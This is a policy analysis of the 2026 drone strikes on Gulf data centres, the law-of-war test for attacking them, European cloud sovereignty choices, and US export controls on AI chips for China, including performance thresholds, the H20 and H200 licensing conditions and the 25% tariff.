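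Nobody has shown publicly that any armed force was using the damaged buildings. The United States requires cloud contractors to keep its military data in the country or on its own bases unless an official authorises an exception, and Just Security found no sign of an exception for the Gulf. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said that the Pentagon's work at Levels 4 and 5 stays in facilities in the United States, but data belonging to contractors, or not used in operations, may have been affected. Claude's use in the war does not prove that the military was using the buildings, since Claude could have run on Amazon's servers in the United States.

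There is still some reason to suspect military use of the Gulf data centres, because running an AI model close to the fighting shortens the delay in getting an answer. For the same reason, Just Security thinks any military work there was more likely to be AI processing than storage. The time saved would make little difference to many tasks, however. A signal takes roughly a tenth of a second to travel from Dubai to Frankfurt and back, which matters when software is steering a drone but hardly at all when it is summarising a report.

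### Why Iran attacked data centres

RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran hit the data centres in the UAE on purpose. Iran's other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise, a data centre is a large target, and the Iranian agency Tasnim afterwards published a list of "legitimate targets" that included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia.

Iran may have wanted to cause economic damage. Gulf governments have spent heavily to attract American technology companies, and bombing those companies makes the region look unsafe for investment and threatens firms that support the US stock market. Iran may also have hoped to weaken or expose military systems, though RUSI thinks Iran had little confidence that this would work and meant the strikes mostly as a warning to companies that supply American forces. Or Iran may have wanted to disrupt daily life, so that people who could not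 pay or reach their bank would feel the war's effects.

So far the attacks have mainly caused disruption. Amazon waived its March charges in the two regions at an estimated cost of $150 million, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Stuck With Months of Repairs After Drone Strikes On Data Centers* (2026). That is less than 0.4% of what AWS earned in the following quarter, although it excludes the cost of rebuilding. At the end of August, the company had not left the Middle East and still planned to open its first Saudi cloud region in December (Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026)).

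Protecting the sites would be expensive. Their fences and guards are meant to stop intruders, but an attacker can shut down a whole building by destroying the cooling units outside it. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official whom Kahn quotes, thinks further building in the Gulf may require missile defences. The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

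### When a data centre is a lawful target

Under the law of armed conflict, a force may attack military objectives but not civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would offer "a definite military advantage" at the time.

A data centre that runs targeting software or stores military intelligence would pass the test. Belonging to a company with military contracts would not be enough, because the test applies to the building rather than its owner. Having been used to train a military model in the past would not be enough either. Just Security concludes that the strikes were unlawful if no armed force was using the Gulf centres or was almost certain to do so.

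Iran's stated reason counts against it, because a force must establish that a target is military before it attacks and may not bomb a building to find out. If there is doubt, the prevailing view is that the attacker must presume the building is civilian. RUSI points out that cloud computing makes a building's military use unusually hard to establish, because providers do not publish where each customer's work runs and can move it between sites.

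If Iran had known of military work in the buildings, the buildings would have been dual-use targets, serving both soldiers and civilians. Iran would still have had to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and lawyers disagree about what that calculation should include.

- The United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as wholly military once a force uses it. Damage to the civilian servers inside does not count.
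- The International Committee of the Red Cross counts the damage to civilian servers and expects the attacker to consider gentler methods, such as a cyber operation against the military ones.

Under either view, an attacker must count foreseeable deaths, injuries and physical damage elsewhere, for example if a hospital loses a system that keeps patients alive. Inconvenience, such as a banking app that stops working, does not count. Whether the loss of civilian data counts as damage is unsettled, a question that matters a good deal after Amazon's announcement in September. The American view gives an enemy of the United States the most freedom to bomb the commercial data centres on which American forces rely.

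If a force keeps copies of its data at several sites, destroying one gives the enemy little military advantage, so civilian harm from the attack is harder to justify. But each additional site that does military work may become a military objective.

The defender must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians, which could mean separating military servers from all civilian ones, or at least from those that hold health and banking data. South Korea built a data centre for its military alone, and when North Korea hacked it, civilian services were unaffected.

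### Computing at home or spread abroad

Governments have good reasons to want national control of data centres, often called cloud sovereignty. Foreign companies and courts have less power over machines that the state owns. The state also knows where those machines are, can guard them and can give military work priority in an emergency. RUSI finds that most governments do not know which commercial data centres each of their critical services depends on.

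Ukraine's experience is the best argument for using commercial cloud services. Microsoft reported in *Defending Ukraine* (2022) that an early Russian cruise missile struck a government data centre. Officials had already begun copying state records to servers abroad, and public services kept running. Keeping data in one place is also dangerous in peacetime. The Korea JoongAng Daily reported that a fire at a South Korean government data centre in September 2025 destroyed 858 terabytes of officials' files that had no outside backup.

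The Gulf attacks support both sides. Customers with copies in other regions recovered, which a law banning copies abroad would have prevented. But the attacks weaken the assumption that an American company's data centre in a third country is a safe place for those copies. Ukraine could store its data in NATO countries that Russia has not dared to bomb. Bahrain and the UAE, which host American forces, had no such immunity. The host countries' ability to deter Russia protected Ukraine's data more than the border did.

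Spreading computing work abroad also makes the network connection more important. Ukrainian units reach Delta largely through Starlink, the American satellite internet service, which failed worldwide for about two and a half hours in July 2025, including along the entire front. Seventeen submarine cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data between Europe, Asia and Africa, so a Gulf state that moves its computing to Europe depends on a route that Yemen's Houthi forces have threatened.

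On this evidence, states need different approaches to storage and computing. Copies of essential data are cheap to keep in several friendly countries, and a state that encrypts them and holds the keys reveals little. Work that must continue when network links fail needs local machines. A single server can run a downloaded open-weight model for a headquarters, and no provider can withdraw it. Serving a whole force or training new models takes far more machines than most countries can duplicate, so they will probably keep renting that capacity.

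### What Europe and NATO have chosen

Most European governments have mixed the two approaches. Estonia keeps copies of its most important state databases in Luxembourg, in a "data embassy" with legal protections like those of a diplomatic mission. Several larger countries and NATO have bought American cloud software for military computing but run it on separate machines.

Germany's armed forces chose Google's cloud software in 2025. Their IT company, BWI, is installing it in its own data centres, with no connection to Google or the internet. The British Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract with Google the same year for a similar isolated cloud. NATO's communications agency ordered one for the alliance's training and analysis centre in Poland. NATO's military command also bought a version of Palantir's Maven.

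Isolation prevents the fastest kinds of cut-off because Google cannot shut the system down remotely. The US government could still stop updates, repairs and new equipment. Software becomes riskier the longer it goes without security updates, but an isolated network is harder to attack, so a country would probably have months or longer to find a replacement, rather than losing access overnight. This does little for a country that expects a long dispute with the United States, which Trump's threats over Greenland in January 2026 made more plausible.

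Some countries have tried to reduce their reliance on American software. Austria's armed forces replaced Microsoft Office with the free LibreOffice on about 16,000 computers, partly because Microsoft was moving its products to the cloud. France has gone further in AI. Its defence ministry signed an agreement with the French company Mistral to run Mistral's models on French infrastructure, and has its own classified AI supercomputer near Paris. But the supercomputer uses Nvidia AI chips, and the French telecoms company Orange built it with an American company, Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

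## What export controls are meant to achieve

France can put Nvidia chips in its military supercomputer because Washington does not want to stop it. American officials disagree about what restricting sales of the same chips to China should achieve. Some want to keep them from China's military, and others want to slow Chinese AI as a whole. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and several Trump officials argued instead for selling China enough second-best chips to keep it dependent on American technology. The administration has also treated access to chips as something to trade for concessions on other matters.

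### Keeping American chips from the PLA

The narrowest purpose of the October 2022 export controls was to stop China's military, intelligence and security services from acquiring sensitive technology with military uses. Alan Estevez, who headed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) when it wrote the rule, called this his "north star" in BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). BIS argued that the Chinese military was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up its decisions, improve autonomous systems and design weapons. The rule itself, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), gives examples ranging from radar and jamming to nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. BIS also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens, a human-rights reason for the controls that does not depend on military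 use.

On this view, every chip the PLA fails to get leaves it with less computing power or a worse substitute. The argument holds only if the PLA wants American chips and American officials can recognise its purchases. Huang repeatedly argued that the Chinese military had no interest in Nvidia's products. Bresnick disputes this, citing the Trump administration's nominee to lead the National Security Agency, who told Congress that the PLA was "aggressively" seeking American chips.

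Military-civil fusion makes purchases for the military harder to recognise, as BIS acknowledged in 2022. Yet by 11 May 2026 BIS had approved exports of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, all of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. Many of these approvals may never have led to a sale, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. But once such companies are allowed to buy the chips, the control works only if they stop the PLA from using their machines.

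Keeping chips from the PLA is the easiest purpose of export controls to justify, but it is probably the hardest to enforce because even small quantities matter. A few hundred smuggled H100s could give many PLA headquarters two each, though they would hardly help a country train the world's best models.

### Slowing Chinese AI as a whole

Three weeks before the October 2022 rule, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, announced a broader aim. The United States had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of its rivals in certain technologies. Sullivan (2022) argued in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that advanced logic and memory chips were so fundamental that the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He pointed to Russia, where he said sanctions had forced arms makers to use chips from dishwashers, though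 we can learn little about training AI from that experience.

Civilian companies fall within this aim because the PLA adopts their models. Sullivan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026 that there was "no meaningful separation" between the military and civilian realms in China. With fewer chips, Chinese companies should train weaker models and release them later, so the PLA should get weaker software, and get it later. This works only if computing power is what holds Chinese developers back and if the PLA relies on their models. The delay also helps little unless American forces take advantage of it, as Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief.

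BIS described its aim more cautiously than Sullivan did, as limiting Chinese AI for uses "contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", although its licensing rule also covered civilian buyers. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) quotes Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*. He says "the real cause" of the controls was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI.

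Chinese critics see this policy as an attempt to contain an economic competitor, with security as the pretext. Experts interviewed for Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) accused Washington of stretching the definition of national security. China's Commerce Ministry objected that the November 2026 rule on rented computing power undermined market rules and disrupted supply chains. *Global Times* is a state newspaper, and the experts it interviewed do not address the PLA's use of civilian AI. They are right about the policy's scope, though, because it deliberately holds back companies that may never work for the PLA. Sullivan would answer that nobody can tell those companies apart from the ones that will.

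### Better software and fewer chips

Other critics doubt that withholding chips can slow China much. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers can also improve AI through better algorithms and model design and cheaper inference, as DeepSeek did with limited hardware. In *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (2025), Rakesh Kumar, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, argues that advanced chips only lower the cost of AI. He argues that China can save money elsewhere, for example on engineering and energy, and will accept higher costs for military systems.

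That is a good argument about a single military system, which may need only a few servers. For a whole country, it holds only if the extra chips are available. If Chinese factories cannot make them and foreign companies are not allowed to sell them to China, China cannot make up the shortfall by spending more.

More efficient software also helps the side with more chips. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief that the most advanced models need more and more computing power, while the amount needed to reach any given level of capability keeps falling. A country with fewer chips can therefore reach the leader's current level after a delay.

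Suppose China has a tenth of America's computing power, and the computing power needed for a given capability halves every year. If training a model takes all of America's computing power today, China can train an equally capable one when the requirement has fallen to a tenth. That takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, halvings, so China is about three years and four months behind. If the requirement halves every six months, the delay is about 20 months. These figures are invented and assume that both countries use the same methods and neither adds chips, but they show how faster efficiency gains can shorten China's delay without removing it.

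### Selling China second-best chips

As Nvidia's chief executive, Huang thought the United States would be safer if China bought American chips. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that he largely convinced Trump and Commerce Secretary Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips keeps it from developing its own. Lutnick made the case on television in July 2025, when the administration decided to allow sales of the H20 again. Quartz reported that he called it Nvidia's "fourth best" chip and wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". David Sacks wanted to take market share from Huawei, according to *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025).

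The mechanism is plausible, because developers who write for CUDA find it hard to switch. Huawei meanwhile loses revenue and the customers whose complaints would help it improve its software. Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst, described the reverse effect to Global Times, saying that Nvidia's advantage from CUDA will weaken if Chinese developers adapt their software to domestic chips.

Bresnick replies that Beijing pursues self-sufficiency whatever Washington sells. Chinese leaders identified advanced chips as a strategic weakness more than a decade ago, and know that Washington could cut off supplies at any time. They recently told data-centre operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers. They have also reportedly told AI companies to use Chinese chips for inference, while considering the H200 for advanced research. On this account, American sales give China computing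 power while it builds its own industry. The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate that Beijing is investing well over $150 billion in chips between 2014 and 2030, a programme that began eight years before the October 2022 controls.

Bresnick is convincing about what the Chinese government wants, but less so about how soon it will achieve it. Private companies usually prefer the better chip, and a ban makes them buy from Huawei whether or not they care about self-sufficiency. Kumar believes that the controls made chips a matter of national pride and prompted a surge of investment. Chinese experts in Zhang (2026), *Nvidia CEO's exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech*, likewise expect tighter curbs to lead to more domestic innovation. Rasser concedes that a self-sufficient China would be more likely to surprise the United States, but he considers permanent dependence unrealistic.

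Sacks's hope of taking business from Huawei has a different weakness. As long as China is short of good chips, Huawei can probably sell all it makes, so Nvidia's sales would add to China's total supply without taking much business from Huawei.

Dependence also gives Washington only slow leverage. Chen expects the H20s and H200s already in China to keep companies' current operations running for another six to 12 months, so a cut-off would mainly hurt companies that want to expand. A customer who knows about the plan can also resist it. Chinese officials reportedly found Lutnick's remarks "insulting" and tightened restrictions on buying the H20, according to TechRadar's *China could move away from Nvidia AI chip quicker than expected*.

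### Trading controls for concessions

A government can also impose or keep a control to trade it for a concession. This works only if China wants the chips enough to offer one and Washington values the concession more than the control. Lutnick's claim that H20 sales to China resumed as part of the magnet deal fits this purpose. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* describes a wider pattern in which the United States is "ratcheting back its own threats" so that adversaries do not cripple vital parts of its economy.

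Selling chips to China in exchange for minerals can make sense for security, since missiles need magnets made from those minerals. But the trade is uneven, because the chips keep working for years even if the deal collapses, while American factories need a steady supply of magnets that Beijing can cut off again.

Fear of losing a deal can discourage the US government from using its controls at all. Caputo and Curi report that on 5 November 2026 Lutnick warned Trump that curbs on companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips would "start a trade war with China". Other officials replied that China was already doing what Lutnick feared, and Trump sided with them.

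Chatham House faults both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating chips as a prize to withhold or trade. It says Washington's policy changes make planning difficult for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, whose companies are in the supply chain. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research academy, told Global Times that Washington eases its controls for a while, "then revokes the licenses". A Chinese buyer who expects that has good reason not to rely on the chips, so using them as a bargaining counter undermines the attempt to make China dependent on them.

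### One rule cannot serve every purpose

Officials with different purposes would make different decisions about the same chip.

| Purpose | Chips China should get | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Keep chips from the PLA | Any, if the buyer will not share them with the PLA | No American chips in PLA systems |
| Slow Chinese AI | None that help much to train or run leading models | Chinese models fall further behind |
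| Keep China dependent | Chips better than China's own, in large numbers | Chinese developers keep writing for CUDA |
| Gain concessions | Those for which Beijing will give most | A deal, followed by looser controls |

Slowing China and keeping it dependent are the hardest aims to combine, because Chinese developers have little reason to choose an American chip over Huawei's unless it is good enough to help them build better models. Lutnick's "fourth best" label for the H20 obscures this conflict because it ranks the chip only against other Nvidia chips. In a July 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) told him that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese chipmakers could produce.

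A month later the House Select Committee on the CCP proposed a compromise. American companies could sell China chips no more than slightly better than the best it made in commercial quantities, and Washington would limit China's total computing power to 10% of America's. The limit is necessary because a buyer can make up for weaker chips with more of them. But it would also keep China from depending much on American chips. If China already had 7% from other sources, American companies could supply only the remaining 3%, and once Chinese factories could provide the full 10%, American companies could supply nothing. China would also qualify for better American chips each time Huawei improved its own. To apply the limit, Washington would need a reliable estimate of all the computing power in China, including smuggled chips.

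### What a temporary lead is worth

The value of a delay depends on how much AI changes in the meantime. A force that is two years behind loses little if progress is slow, because its models do nearly the same work as new ones. If progress is fast, it might have software that summarises reports while its rival has software that can plan a campaign. Some people expect superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans in all intellectual tasks, and think it could improve itself, which might turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. Others worry less about which country leads than about who gets the technology at all, and Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* proposes treating AI chips "more like uranium".

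In a January 2026 essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Tal Feldman describe eight possible worlds, based on whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the lead or planning to imitate. If superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy, and China is racing for it, they would tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability".

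A February 2026 Brookings article argues for looser controls if superintelligence is not near, because the controls would then bring no decisive advantage while shutting American companies out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and letting Chinese chips replace theirs. The article relies on the belief that AI scaling had "hit a wall". Models have improved rapidly since then, which weakens that belief, but the argument could still persuade someone who expects progress to slow later. It overlooks, however, that if models stopped improving, the differences between armed forces would lie more in how many copies each could run, which depends on chips.

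The choice between strict export controls and generous sales can depend on how soon one expects AI to transform warfare. Suppose, hypothetically, that strict controls keep China two years behind but push it to complete its own chip industry by 2035, whereas generous sales would delay that until 2040. Someone who expects AI to transform warfare before 2030 will choose the controls, because the lead comes when it matters most. Someone who expects gradual change over several decades may prefer five more years of Chinese dependence and American sales. If Bresnick is right that China will become self-sufficient at about the same time either way, the only drawback of the controls in this example is the lost sales.

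Rapid progress does not strengthen the case for every control, though. Installed chips keep working, so a new restriction may take a year or more to have much effect, which could be too late. A Chinese government that feared permanent inferiority might also take greater risks to avoid it.

In November 2026 the Trump administration adopted the language of superintelligence but did not settle on one purpose for its export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule on rented computing power in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which also commits the United States to promoting its technology worldwide for legitimate commercial use. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Such a credit is unusual, and it is consistent with the reports of resistance at the Commerce Department.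 On 20 November, the day after the rule took effect, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions.

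## The US rules on exporting AI chips

The US controls exports of AI chips through the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets BIS change the rules without prior notice or public comment, so American policy on chips for China has changed direction several times since 2022 without a vote in Congress.

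### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

BIS keeps a list of controlled goods that gives their technical specifications and the countries for which exporters need a licence. AI chips for data centres are listed under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. BIS consults the departments of State, War and Energy on each application. Officials applying a "presumption of denial" refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to grant it, while those applying "case-by-case review" start with no presumption either way. Much of the dispute over chips for China is about which standard BIS should apply.

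Other controls depend on the buyer. An exporter needs a licence to send an organisation on the Entity List almost anything covered by American export rules, including goods that anyone else in China could buy freely. The Congressional Research Service noted that, as of September 2025, the list still did not include CXMT, the company leading China's effort to make high-bandwidth memory.

The military end-use rule also applies to buyers that BIS has not named. An exporter needs a licence for certain goods if it knows that they are meant for a military user or purpose in China, Russia or a few other countries. Knowing includes being aware that this is highly probable, so a seller can't ignore warning signs. Still, a seller that makes reasonable checks often isn't liable for what the customer does later, and BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed buyers in China.

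The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies restricts the Pentagon's own contracts and doesn't by itself stop anyone from selling chips to a company on it. BIS could therefore lawfully approve sales to Alibaba and Tencent.

These controls cover only goods that are subject to American rules, which include goods made in the United States or shipped through it. A chip made in Taiwan and sold in Asia may never enter the United States, so BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule to cover it.

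Suppose TSMC makes an H100 in Taiwan, a Taiwanese company builds it into a server, and a dealer in Singapore sells the server to a firm in Shanghai. The rule for AI chips has one test for how the chip was made and another for where it is going. A chip meets the production test if it is the direct product of certain American technology, or if it comes from a factory whose major equipment is a direct product of such technology. The H100 meets this test because TSMC's factories use machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. It also meets the destination test because China is in Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. The dealer therefore needs a licence from BIS, even though the server has never been in the United States. Since October 2023, the rule has also covered sales to companies headquartered in D:5 countries wherever they operate, so the dealer would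 need a licence to supply the Shanghai firm's subsidiary in Malaysia too.

A foreign company that ignores the rule risks fines and a place on the Entity List. For TSMC, a listing would mean losing access to American machines and spare parts, so it has sufficient reason to comply.

BIS has applied the same reasoning to Chinese chips. In May 2025 it concluded that Huawei had violated American controls in developing its Ascend processors, and warned that anyone using them would also be violating the controls. BIS has little power to enforce this inside China, but companies elsewhere that depend on American technology have to take the warning seriously.

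### Measuring a chip's performance

BIS needs a measure of power that an exporter can calculate from a data sheet. It uses two:

- Total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers
- Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's processor dies in square millimetres

Most AI chips run faster on shorter numbers. The A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP, the speed in trillions multiplied by the bit length, is about 4,990 either way, so a company can't lower a chip's TPP by quoting its speed at a different precision. The H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 15,800. The H200 has the same processor and the same TPP, but more and faster memory. The H20 does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about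 2,370.

Under the current text, a data-centre chip needs a licence for China if it meets any of these conditions:

- TPP of 4,800 or more
- TPP of 1,600 or more, and a density of 5.92 or more
- TPP of 2,400 to 4,800, and a density of 1.6 to 5.92
- TPP of 1,600 or more, and a density of 3.2 to 5.92

BIS treats chips that meet only the last two conditions less strictly, and an exporter can sometimes ship them after giving notice.

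The density limits exist because customers can combine small chips. Three chips with a TPP of 1,700 each would together exceed an A100, though each is far below the 4,800 threshold. With a die of 200 square millimetres, each chip would have a density of 8.5 and need a licence. To avoid the licence requirement, the designer would have to spread the same processing power over more than 530 square millimetres, which wastes expensive silicon. The limits don't cover chips with a TPP below 1,600, whatever their density.

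### Three chips designed for China

BIS first restricted the A100 and H100 in August 2022 through a letter to Nvidia, using its power to inform a single company that certain sales need a licence. The general rule followed in October, along with controls on chipmaking equipment. The rule covered chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS chose the second condition because training a large model depends on fast links between processors.

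A chip had to meet both conditions for the export limits to apply, so Nvidia needed to change only one. It sold China the A800 and H800, which had the same processors as the A100 and H100 but limited the links between chips to 400 gigabytes a second. Slower links hamper a large training cluster, but good engineers can work around some of the loss. DeepSeek used H800s for its language model.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on links and added the density limits, which brought both chips under the controls. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 further countries, to make it harder to route chips to China through them. Nvidia responded with the H20, which uses the H100's large die with many of its processing units switched off. Its TPP is just over 1% below the 2,400 limit, and its density is 2.9, below the limit of 3.2.

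| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | Did the October 2022 rule cover it? | Did the October 2023 rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,990 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 and H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

TPP doesn't measure memory speed. The H20 can fetch 4 terabytes of data a second from memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100. The headquarters that wanted a 70-billion-parameter model to read 10 million tokens an hour would need nine H20s instead of two H100s. But when writing an answer to one user, two H20s could produce up to 57 tokens a second, compared with 48 for two H100s. The October 2023 rule therefore restricted training much more than inference, just as reasoning models and agents were making inference more important.

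Nvidia did all this openly and lawfully. Chip designers can see from a published threshold exactly what they may sell, and Nvidia needed only months to redesign its products, while BIS took a year to revise its rule. A limit on each chip also doesn't restrict how many chips a company can buy. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that by October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the controls. If each card had a TPP just under 2,400, together they would have the rated computing power of about 450,000 H100s, though they would be much harder to combine for one large job.

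### Memory, foundries and the rest of the world

In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory sold separately from a processor. It wanted to keep this memory from Chinese chipmakers, which could not yet make enough of it. Exports to China require a licence if a memory stack's bandwidth in gigabytes a second, divided by its area in square millimetres, is more than 2. A stack of the type used in the H100 transfers around 800 gigabytes a second and takes up roughly 110 square millimetres, which gives about 7. Every stack in production at the time was over the limit. A stack already mounted beside a processor is subject to the rules for that processor instead, so Nvidia could continue to sell the H20.

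BIS issued two more rules in the Biden administration's last week, in January 2025. One closed a gap in foundries' checks. TSMC had manufactured processor dies for a Chinese customer, and investigators found the same kind of die in a Huawei accelerator. A foundry cannot always tell what a chip is for, because a customer can describe an accelerator as something else. BIS told foundries to presume that any advanced processor they make is a controlled AI chip. They can set that presumption aside if BIS has approved the designer, or if a trusted packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion). The transistor count is a crude test, but it is harder to misreport than a chip's intended use.

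The other was the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 partners could trade AI chips freely. China, Russia and other adversaries faced a presumption of denial. Most countries fell in between, with a limit on the total computing power they could buy under ordinary licences. The limit was a TPP of 790 million per country from 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, though data centres that BIS had approved in advance could receive more. The rule would also have restricted exports of the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models, and Chinese customers' use of computing power rented abroad.

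The Trump administration withdrew the rule before companies had to start complying on 15 May 2025, citing harm to American chipmakers and innovation, according to CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*. Chinese companies could still largely rent AI chips abroad until BIS's rule of November 2026.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 by letter in April 2025. BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip with comparable memory or link speeds, neither of which the published limits covered. Nvidia lost $4.5 billion on inventory and purchase orders it could no longer use.

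The reversal needed no new rule either. The licence requirement stayed in place, and in August BIS granted licences for the H20 and for AMD's MI308, on condition that the companies gave the government 15% of the proceeds. Decisions by letter and licence are quick, which helps when BIS needs to close a gap in the controls. But outsiders have little to examine, because the law normally keeps licence applications confidential.

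### Conditions for selling the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, whose TPP is nearly seven times the H20's, in return for 25% for the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. For exports to customers in China and Macau, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, provided that the chip and the sale met several conditions:

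- The chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second.
- It was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
- Shipments of that product to China and Macau do not exceed 50% of those to American users.
- The exports do not delay American orders or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American users.
- An independent American laboratory has tested samples from each shipment in the United States.
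- The buyer screens its customers, guards the chips and has no military purpose for them.

The H200 is well within the limits, with a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes a second. The limits seem to be based on AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900. They exclude Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000. The requirement that a chip already be on sale stops Nvidia from designing another product for China just below the new limit.

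The 50% cap is looser than it looks because it applies to each product separately. Unlike the 10% ceiling proposed by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, it does not limit China's total. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American users, it could send half a million to China, which would then have received a third of all H200s in the two countries. China could still have a much smaller share of their computing power, because American companies have been moving to newer chips that don't count towards the cap. But that share could rise if China bought several eligible models.

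The supply condition could be stricter in practice. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the committee's chairman, John Molenaar, warned the Commerce Department in January that the worldwide memory shortage might make the condition hard to meet. Any H200 for China uses memory that could have gone into an accelerator for an American customer.

The customer checks depend most on trust. An applicant has to list the buyer's remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and the buyer must keep out users whom American rules prohibit. For a Chinese cloud company, those include China's armed forces. BIS would find compliance hard to verify, because remote use of a chip leaves much less to inspect than a shipment of goods.

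### The 25% payment

The government's share of chip sales has a doubtful legal basis. When the H20 deal set the share at 15%, the Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the 2018 act forbids BIS to charge for considering or issuing a licence. The Constitution does allow fees for services, but in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo rather than on the exporter's use of the harbour. A percentage of chip sales is open to the same objection.

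For the H200, the administration found another way to collect the money. Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must enter the US first. Importers pay a 25% tariff when the chips arrive, and the chips are tested in a laboratory before being shipped to China. This is the narrow chip tariff that exempts American data centres. It covers two technical ranges. One is a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 with a memory speed of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes a second, which fits the H200, and the other fits the MI325X. Importers can often reclaim duties on goods they re-export, but they cannot reclaim this one. Pillsbury concludes that in practice the tariff seems to apply to chips intended for China.

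An import tariff is easier to defend than a share of export sales, because a 1962 trade law lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. A court might still decide that a duty falling almost entirely on goods in transit is in effect an export tax. It is also hard to see how importing a chip for a laboratory test threatens national security. But Nvidia and AMD, the companies best placed to sue, want the licences, so the courts may never rule on the tariff. Pillsbury mentions that they might instead be able to use a customs bond, which lets goods enter duty-free for testing if they leave within a set time.

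### How many H200s reached China

BIS approved far more chips than China received. In late February, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold China any H200s (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had meanwhile pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In July, Kessler described exports so far as "minimal". Shepardson and Freifeld report that the approved buyers had just been joined by a unit of ZTE, a telecoms company that pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally sending American technology to Iran.

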